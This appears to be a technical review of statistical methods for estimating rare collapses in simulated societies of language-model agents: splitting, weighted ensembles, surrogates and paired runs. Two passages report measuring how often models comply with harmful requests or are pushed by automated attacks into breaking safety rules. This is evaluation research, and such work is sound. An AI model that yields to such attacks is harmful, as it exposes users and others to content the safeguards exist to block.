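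Suppose 100 simulated fisheries each carry 1% of the probability, and after three months 95 have a healthy lake and five have a depleted one. Researchers continue 50 copies from each group. Each healthy copy now carries 95%/50 = 1.9%, and each depleted copy carries 5%/50 = 0.1%. If ten depleted copies and no healthy ones collapse, the estimate is 1%. If one healthy copy also collapses, the estimate rises to 2.9%.

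Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, prove that this estimate is unbiased for text generation whatever progress score or grouping researchers use, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one copy. A poor score still makes the estimate noisier. They also cite an earlier proof for a broad class of random processes, which is useful for agents with long memories because it includes processes in which the next step depends on the whole history.

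### Restarting a society from the middle

López and Azarbahram require two things of a simulator: it must resume from a saved state, and each restart must use new, independent randomness. They note that most simulators of communication networks already do both. A society of language-model agents has more to save:

- the world state, including stocks, balances, locations, closed buildings, laws and the simulated date;
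- every agent's memory, and any conversation history that will go into its next prompt;
- pending messages, unfinished votes and the order in which agents will act;
- tool state, such as files, databases and programs that are still running.

The models themselves are usually simple to restore, because a language model keeps nothing between requests. But some hosted services store conversations or hidden reasoning on the company's servers, where researchers may be unable to copy them. The company may also update the model after researchers save a checkpoint but before they use it, in which case the continuation would belong to a different configuration.

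An item missing from a checkpoint can change the result without causing an error message. For example, if the checkpoint leaves out an unread threat, the recipient may stay calm in every copy. Researchers can test for this by restoring a checkpoint and checking that the next prompt exactly matches the one in the original run.

If agents read live news or prices from the internet, a copy continued a day later will see different information from the run it came from, and copies continued at the same time will all see the same news. Returning a simulator to a checkpoint also cannot undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. Researchers could avoid both problems by replacing the live service with a simulated one that draws its events at random.

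Copies also need randomness to diverge. At temperature zero, the setting GovSim used, sampling provides none. If the world contains no random events either, 100 copies of a checkpoint will make nearly the same decisions. Small rounding differences on a company's servers may separate a few of them, but researchers cannot control or rely on these differences. Raising the temperature only for the copies would not solve the problem, because the later stages would estimate the collapse probability of a different society.

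If only the starting conditions are random, researchers can use *subset simulation*. This also multiplies success rates across levels, but it makes small random changes to the starting conditions of successful runs instead of continuing those runs. It keeps a change only if the new run still reaches the level, and it applies a correction so that the sample follows the original distribution of starting conditions.

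### What a progress score can miss

The ideal progress score is the probability that a run will collapse, given its history so far. Researchers don't know that probability, but splitting can work with any score that puts states in roughly the right order. López and Azarbahram recommend a score that tends to rise as failure approaches, gives early warning, and corresponds to something people understand.

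A severity score may give that warning too late. In WolfSociety, severity is high only when harmful messages have spread widely and the market is also disturbed. During the promotion phase of a pump-and-dump scheme, most agents may already have heard the messages while the market is still calm, so severity is low although the danger is high. A progress score that added the two measurements would rise as the messages spread, reflecting a step towards collapse.

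The time left also matters. A lake with 40 tons of fish is in more danger in month 2 than in month 12, when the run is about to end.

Sudden collapses are harder to estimate. Suppose a fishery has a 0.1% chance of a gradual collapse through the levels and a 0.1% chance that the agents empty a healthy lake in one month. Splitting makes the gradual route easier to observe, but only the 100 first-stage runs can reveal the sudden one. In about 90% of experiments, none of those runs collapses suddenly, and the estimate is around 0.1%, half the true total. In most of the others, one sudden collapse raises the estimate by about a percentage point.

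The estimate is still right on average, but splitting gives no advantage over plain Monte Carlo for sudden collapses that skip the levels. Twenty repetitions would include 2,000 first-stage runs, and there is a 14% chance that none of them would collapse suddenly. In that case, researchers can still report a 95% upper limit of about 0.15% on the probability that a first-stage run does so.

The score can also miss a slow collapse. If researchers score an Emergence World town by its crimes, a town that collapses from neglect will never reach the first level. A score based on the agents' energy and credits would cover both violence and neglect. Researchers could also calculate a separate score for each known route to collapse and use the highest, but the same number of paths would then be divided among the routes.

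Explanations of past collapses may suggest what to include. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the risk of an extreme event to particular agents, times and behaviours. A common tool for this kind of attribution is the *Shapley value*, the average amount an action adds to the risk across every order in which the actions could be introduced.

For example, suppose one fisher hoards fish and another blocks a catch limit. The risk of collapse is 0% without either action, 20% with hoarding alone, 0% with blocking alone and 80% with both. Hoarding adds 20 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50 points. Blocking adds 0 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 80, the total increase in risk. With more actions, researchers can total the values for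 each agent, month or type of behaviour.

If hoarding in the early months accounts for most of the risk across several collapses, it is a good candidate for the progress score. Researchers would still have to check how often it occurs in runs that stay intact, because a behaviour can contribute to every known collapse and also be common in healthy societies. Splitting runs on a score based on such a behaviour would copy many harmless runs.

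Attribution also requires an example of collapse. If ordinary runs produce none, the examples have to come from stress tests, where societies may collapse in different ways. With a weighted ensemble, a misleading attribution would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

### Results from single language models

Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensembles on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often it would continue an innocent opening with text that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. For one opening, plain sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each weighted-ensemble estimate used 14,336 samples, and they made 40 estimates per method.

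They compared several ways of grouping the unfinished stories. One used the toxicity score throughout, and another started with the model's internal values and switched to the toxicity score later. The gain in the table is the number of plain samples needed to match the precision of one weighted-ensemble sample.

| Grouping | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of the estimates | Gain |
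|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Internal values, then toxicity score (best version) | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The obvious progress score made splitting less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the first words of a story contain little evidence of how it will end. The best version only halved the number of samples needed, but its individual estimates were more useful. About 3% of them were zero, while plain sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time.

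The match between 1.29 and the reference value of 1.24 is partly luck. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%, and the average of the 40 estimates is uncertain by about 25%. Liu and colleagues also ran the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72, higher than the 2.94 expected from plain sampling, so the large savings that Angell and colleagues reported may not hold for every task.

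A second experiment used 1,024 samples per method and five repetitions to estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, would comply with harmful requests. For disinformation, the reference probability was 2.59%. The weighted ensemble gave 2.23% with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, no better than the roughly 0.50 points expected from plain sampling. For requests about illegal goods, which succeeded 0.25% of the time, the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with about 0.16 for plain sampling. Five repetitions are too few to measure these differences well, but it makes sense that splitting helps more when the event is rarer.

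The weighted ensemble had a clear advantage when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of a toxic story afterwards. They lowered the classifier's threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common, and reused the existing stories. The weighted-ensemble versions that used internal values gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while the two methods that had steered the model towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. Researchers who disagree about what counts as collapse could apply several definitions to the same saved runs.

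*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to a model's internal values instead of its text. It uses the same task, models and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton's tests. The progress score is the target token's output score minus the highest score of any other token. The method fits a distribution to the model's last internal values before the output and draws samples from it. It then discards the samples with the lowest progress scores, copies the rest, and moves the copies in small random steps that must keep their progress scores above the current level.

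Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The best extrapolation method rarely did so but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closest to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the evaluation penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, extrapolation scored best.

Splitting may find internal values that don't correspond to any real input. Researchers would face a similar risk if they edited a society's saved state to bring it closer to collapse, because a real run might never reach the edited state. They can avoid this risk by continuing real runs instead.

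Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, is a form of subset simulation that learns its progress score from labelled examples. It converts each example into a list of numbers and measures how close new cases lie to known failures. On altered images of handwritten digits, which a classifier got wrong about 0.40% of the time, SCARCE's estimates of the error rate were between 0.402% and 0.403%. Subset simulation with a conventional hand-made score gave 0.96%.

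Wang and colleagues then estimated how often users would get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Their data contained 2,016 requests, each put through 20 rounds of automated attack. To make the event rare, they multiplied the attackers' success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among all users. The best score gave an average error of 2.6%, compared with 56.6% for a score carried over from the image experiment. But these errors were measured against reference values that were uncertain by about 28%, so the best score's estimates may be more than 2.6% from the true rates.

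SCARCE estimates the probability of a high score and then uses labelled data to convert it into a probability of failure. When the old conversion was used on another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the conversion with labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. Researchers would probably also need to recalibrate a score learned from one society's collapses before using it on another.

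Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the success rates are not biased upwards, the splitting estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 or more times its target. The estimate can still be too low if the score misses a route to failure.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method called *transition path sampling*. The method starts with a finished text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that favours extreme results, and corrects for this bias when estimating probabilities. The method could also work on a society if researchers saved checkpoints throughout a run.

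Dorman and colleagues studied how often an eight-million-parameter story model wrote text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, path sampling measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. In the rarest range, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so they trust only the estimates' order of magnitude. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole chains of related texts, because texts within a chain are not independent.

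The samples also showed what the rare failures looked like. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. The method works from the model's outputs alone, but Dorman and colleagues warn that it needs a score that changes smoothly. If the score stays at zero until the failure occurs, the sampler has no way to select outputs that are closer to failure.

### Results from systems with interacting parts

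We can infer little from the evidence on single models about agents that respond to one another. But weighted ensembles have a long record in simulations with many interacting parts. Liu and colleagues trace them to a 1996 simulation of proteins binding together, and researchers have since used them widely to simulate molecules and biochemical systems. Those simulators have explicit physical rules and measurable distances, which make states easier to save and progress easier to score than in a simulated town where agents talk to one another.

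In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) tested fixed-level splitting on a simulated wireless service. The simulation is much simpler than a society. It has a single queue of work, whose capacity falls under random stress and then recovers. The service fails if its delay stays above 100 milliseconds for five seconds.

The progress score has two parts. The first rises from 0 to 1 as the delay approaches the limit, and the second rises from 0 to 1 as the time spent above the limit approaches five seconds. López set levels at 0.1, 1, 1.5 and 2. A similar score could suit a society that collapses only if a shortage lasts, because it separates the start of the shortage from the failure to recover.

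Both methods had a budget of five million simulation steps, enough for about 4,167 plain Monte Carlo runs. The smallest non-zero estimate plain Monte Carlo could give was therefore about 0.024%, or one failure in 4,167 runs, while splitting gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower. López does not check the lowest estimates against an independent reference, so the experiment shows that splitting can reach such rare failures but not how accurately it estimates their probability.

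López also used the checkpoints to compare remedies. When the delay first reached its limit, the simulator ran 25 continuations under each of up to nine recovery settings and selected the setting with the best balance of risk and cost. Researchers could similarly test several catch limits from saved fishery states with 40 tons left. This would show which limit works best in a crisis without waiting for a new crisis in every run.

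No published work appears to have applied splitting to a whole society of language-model agents. WolfSociety would be a practical place to start because it measures severity every day and takes little compute to run. Researchers could choose a harmful fraction at which about 1% of runs collapse, measure that rate with 9,900 plain runs, and check whether repeated splitting gives the same rate with less compute.

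## Replacing some language-model runs with cheaper simulations

Splitting reduces the number of runs, but a language model still makes every decision in them. A *surrogate* is a model that needs less compute, such as a set of written rules or a small neural network trained on the agents' past decisions, and it can replace some or all of the language-model agents. Researchers can use it to replace the agents outright, to find starting conditions worth simulating in full, or to make a rough estimate of the collapse probability and then correct it with a smaller number of full runs. If they replace the agents outright, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the surrogate reproduces the agents' behavior.

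### Replacing the agents outright

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes how to replace the language model with a simple formula that determines every agent's decisions. Researchers collect a few hundred to a few thousand of the model's decisions on the simulation's own prompts, which costs a few dollars, and fit the formula to them. A laptop can then run a large society.

A surrogate that predicts single decisions well can still mispredict the group's behaviour, because it soon has to respond to situations that its own earlier decisions created. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this on 9,455 published runs in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. Adding the opinions of each agent's neighbours improved predictions of single decisions in all 16 settings. Whether it also improved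 group forecasts depended on how the test questions and networks differed from the training ones.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) uses a fitted surrogate to replace language-model calls, because simulating its 17 agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls. In some situations that arose only in group runs, the surrogate predicted that an agent would stay put when the language model moved. The team revised the surrogate, froze it and checked it against 44 new group runs. This is a sensible test of typical behaviour, but even if none of the 44 runs collapsed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the collapse probability would be 6.6%.

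### WolfSociety with and without language models

In WolfSociety, the market simulation in which most agents already follow rules, Zhang and colleagues compared a version with no language model with two hybrid versions. They ran six seeds per condition and measured the collapse boundary, the harmful fraction at which half of the runs collapse.

| Version | Language-model agents, at most | Boundary, 100 agents | Boundary, 1,000 agents | 95% interval for the exponent |
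|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | none | 4.75% | 3.00% | −0.009 to 0.251 |
| Hybrid | 5 of 100, 9 of 1,000 | 5.00% | 3.00% | −0.063 to 0.289 |
| Hybrid, doubled | 10 of 100, 18 of 1,000 | 4.75% | 2.80% | −0.081 to 0.276 |

An exponent of zero would mean that society size has no effect on the boundary. All three intervals include zero, so six seeds cannot establish the trend within any one version, let alone show that the trends are equal.

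At 100 agents, the boundaries in the rules-only and hybrid versions differ by only 0.25 percentage points, or a quarter of one agent. The rules look good enough for estimating roughly where collapse becomes common in this market. But at least 95% of the agents in the standard hybrid follow the same rules as in the rules-only version, so the comparison gives little evidence about replacing a whole population of language-model agents.

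It also does not determine the probability of rare collapse. Two versions can both collapse half the time at a harmful fraction of 3% and still have very different collapse probabilities at 1%. If none of six runs collapses at 1%, the upper limit on the collapse probability there is 39%.

### Light Society: one billion agents

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system called Light Society. For each topic, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to determine the outcomes of about 400,000 encounters in which one agent tries to influence another's opinion, and trained a small neural network on the results. They then stored the network's output for all 900 million combinations of profiles and opinions, so each simulated encounter needs only a table lookup.

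In their main test of stability, Guan and colleagues ran a simulation five times with different seeds. In each run, a billion agents spent 100 rounds exchanging opinions on whether the Earth is flat. For each round, they divided the standard deviation of each opinion's share across the runs by its mean share. The ratio peaked at 0.0038% for agreement and disagreement and 0.0060% for neutrality.

A separate test used a million agents and sent half of the encounters to a live language model. The seed was fixed, so the differences between the five runs came from the model's own variation. These differences peaked at 0.14% for agreement, 0.16% for disagreement and 0.34% for neutrality.

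Averaging over so many agents would produce figures of this size even if the agents ignored one another. In the billion-agent network, 800 million agents can change their opinions. If each picked one of the three opinions at random, the share holding any one opinion would vary by about 0.005% between runs. In a population 1,000 times smaller, that share would vary about 32 times as much, so most of the increase in the second test could come from its smaller population.

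A rare collective failure would not average out, because it would move many agents in the same direction at once. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of a panic. About 95% of five-run experiments would include no panic, and their opinion shares would look just as stable. Five runs give only five observations of whether the society panics, no matter how many agents each run contains.

### How a surrogate loses the tail

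Light Society's table stores a single outcome for each combination of profiles and opinions. If the language model would change an agent's mind in 2% of encounters of a certain kind, the table will probably record no change, and the agent will never change its mind in those encounters. A collapse that begins with a few unusual decisions could then be impossible in the surrogate.

Training can also make a surrogate miss collapses. If one decision in 10,000 starts a panic, a surrogate that never produces that decision can still match the language model on 99.99% of decisions. Healthy runs contain no examples of how agents behave when the lake is nearly empty, so the surrogate's predictions there are extrapolations.

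A network can predict single decisions accurately and still misjudge how often even common events happen. On the topic of a future city on Mars, Guan and colleagues compared versions of their network saved at different stages of training. The most accurate version was off by 7.1 percentage points in its estimate of the share of encounters that change an opinion, while a slightly less accurate version was off by 2.5. They therefore recommend choosing, from the most accurate versions, the one that best reproduces the overall distribution. That check would still miss an event too rare to appear in the test data.

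*mfEGRA* (2019), an engineering method for estimating failure probabilities, trains its surrogate to be most accurate near the boundary between safe and failed states and gives up some accuracy elsewhere. It runs each new compute-heavy simulation where the result is expected to improve the estimate of that boundary most. For a fishery, this would mean asking the language model about half-empty lakes and hungry agents more often than about full lakes.

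### Using cheap runs to choose full ones

A surrogate that is wrong for many inputs can still help researchers decide what to simulate in full. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews such methods for engineering models. Researchers use the surrogate to explore the possible inputs and find regions where failure seems likely. They then run the full model more often in those regions and use importance-sampling weights to recover the original failure probability.

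Suppose a rules-only simulation of a fishery collapses mainly after severe droughts, which occur in 2% of runs. Researchers could use severe droughts in half of their language-model runs, draw the other half from milder conditions, and weight the results to reflect the true 2% frequency. Collapse is still measured in the language-model runs, so if the rules-only simulation exaggerates the danger of drought, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. Rules-only runs can also help researchers choose the levels for splitting.

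This works only for dangers that the surrogate can represent. If its agents never quarrel, researchers cannot use it to identify starting conditions that lead to quarrels, and they will find collapses caused by quarrels only if some happen to occur in the other half of the runs.

### Correcting a cheap estimate with paired runs

In a *paired run*, researchers simulate the full society and the surrogate from the same starting conditions, with as many of the same random draws as possible. Let C be 1 if the full society collapses and 0 if it does not, and let S be the same for the surrogate. In every pair,

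C = S + (C − S).

Averaging both sides over all possible pairs gives

full collapse probability = cheap collapse probability + average of (C − S).

Researchers estimate the surrogate's collapse probability from a very large number of surrogate runs, and the average difference between the full society and the surrogate from a smaller number of paired runs. The difference is 1 when only the full society collapses, −1 when only the surrogate does, and 0 when they agree. The sum of the two estimates is right on average even if the surrogate is biased, because the average difference measures the bias.

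Let C be 1 if a full language-model run collapses and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the simpler simulation paired with it. Suppose both collapse probabilities are about 1%, researchers know the simpler simulation's probability precisely, and the two simulations disagree in 0.2% of pairs, equally often in each direction. C − S then has variance 0.002, while C alone has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The correction therefore needs about one fifth as many full runs as plain Monte Carlo, or 2,000 instead of 9,900 for a relative standard error of 10%.

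The surrogate runs also take compute. Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula for how best to divide a compute budget between surrogate and full runs. In this example, the two kinds of run together would take about 22% as much compute as plain Monte Carlo if a surrogate run takes a thousandth as much as a full one, 28% if it takes a hundredth, and 52% if it takes a tenth.

Two thousand pairs would include only about four disagreements, too few to estimate the correction's precision well. With 500 pairs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no disagreements. The correction and its estimated error would then both be zero, although the full society could still collapse when the surrogate does not in up to 0.6% of runs. Researchers should also train the surrogate on runs separate from these pairs, because it may fit its training runs too well and make disagreements look rarer than they are.

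The disagreement rate must be low relative to the collapse probability for the surrogate to be useful for the correction. If the surrogate and the language-model simulation each collapsed in 0.1% of runs and disagreed in 0.2% of pairs, they would never collapse together. The surrogate would then be useless for the correction, even though its outcome would match the language-model simulation's in 99.8% of pairs.

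### Why societies are hard to pair

A rule-based simulation can share the starting stock, the weather and the order in which agents act with a language-model run, but it has no equivalent of the language model's choice of words. Small differences in wording can send even two language-model runs of the same configuration in opposite directions, so a rule-based simulation can't be expected to match the outcome of each individual run.

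In the earlier example, 1% of runs have a severe scenario and 90% of those collapse, while only 0.1% of runs under ordinary conditions collapse. Suppose researchers had a perfect copy of the society that took no compute to run, and paired its runs with the original's by scenario only. Outcomes would differ in 0.38% of pairs, so the correction would need 38% as many full runs as plain Monte Carlo. If every run instead had the same 1% risk whatever its starting conditions, outcomes would differ in 1.98% of pairs, and the correction would need twice as many full runs as plain Monte Carlo. Chaudhuri and Willcox avoid this increase by multiplying the surrogate's contribution by a coefficient, which should be close to zero when the paired outcomes are unrelated.

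Storing replies can delay the point at which paired runs diverge. WolfSociety saves every language-model reply and reuses it when exactly the same request occurs again. Even a slight difference in prices changes the request, so the model has to generate a new reply. Reuse is a drawback for studying rare events, because runs that send the same request all get the same reply and never sample an unusual one.

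Pairing single decisions is much easier than pairing whole runs. In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated how 10 million agents would respond over eight rounds to news of a chemical attack on a subway. In each round, the language model answered for selected agents, and the software inferred the answers of similar ones. The model also answered for some agents with unusual profiles, because the software might have given them the answers of more typical agents. The team then asked the model about a random sample of the inferred cases and used the differences between its answers and the inferred ones to correct the overall opinion shares. The method used 381 times fewer model calls than a full simulation.

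APS uses a correction of the same form as the one for collapse, but applies it to opinion shares within a run. The audited answers do not change the agents' stored opinions, so an inference error can still affect later rounds. No published work appears to have used paired runs to estimate the collapse probability of a language-model society.

### Stopping runs early

Researchers can also save computation by ending a run once its outcome is certain, such as when a GovSim lake has collapsed or a WolfSociety run's severity has reached 1. This does not bias the estimated collapse probability, but researchers won't see how much worse the run would have become. It saves little when collapse is rare, because at least 99% of runs may have to continue to the end.

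Larger savings require stopping runs that merely look safe. Suppose researchers apply a predictor to each 15-day run after day 3, and it marks 90% of runs as safe. The true collapse probability is 1%, no run collapses before day 3, and the predictor misses 27% of collapses. If researchers stop the safe-looking runs and count them as intact, they will estimate 0.73%, no matter how many runs they make. Treating the stopped runs as censored in a survival curve gives a worse estimate of 7.3%, because only the riskier runs remain under observation.

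Researchers can remove the bias by continuing a random tenth of the safe-looking runs and counting each as ten. If every simulated day takes the same amount of computation, this method uses 35% as much per starting run as plain Monte Carlo. But any collapse in those continued runs also counts as ten, which makes the estimate noisier. To reach the same precision as plain Monte Carlo, the method would need 22% more computation in total. With a predictor that missed only 3% of collapses, it would need 55% less.

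Akkil and colleagues suggest that such predictors may be possible. They report that within the first week, the Emergence World towns had visibly diverged and their broad outcomes were essentially fixed. This still needs testing, because they compared one published run from each of five towns, and each town used a different model. The early differences may only reflect which model was running, which researchers already know. The Grok town also died out within four days, so its first week includes the outcome to be predicted.

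Predicting collapse from crime, the most obvious early signal, would have given the wrong answer for two towns. The Gemini town was violent but survived, and the GPT-5-mini town died out despite being largely peaceful.

A proper test would use many runs of one configuration, some of which collapse. Researchers would fix the predictor and the day of the decision in advance, then run new societies to the horizon regardless of its predictions. They should also compare the predictor with a simple baseline, because in one of Itkin's tests, a two-state model fitted to the first three rounds forecast the group's behavior better than a more detailed network model adjusted to the same rounds.

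Validating a predictor takes many runs when collapse is rare. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 3% of collapses, researchers would need about 100 collapses with no misses. At a collapse probability of 1%, that takes about 10,000 complete runs, which would already be enough to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10%. Validation is therefore worthwhile mainly if researchers can reuse the predictor on similar configurations, where they would still need to continue some safe-looking runs to check that it still works.
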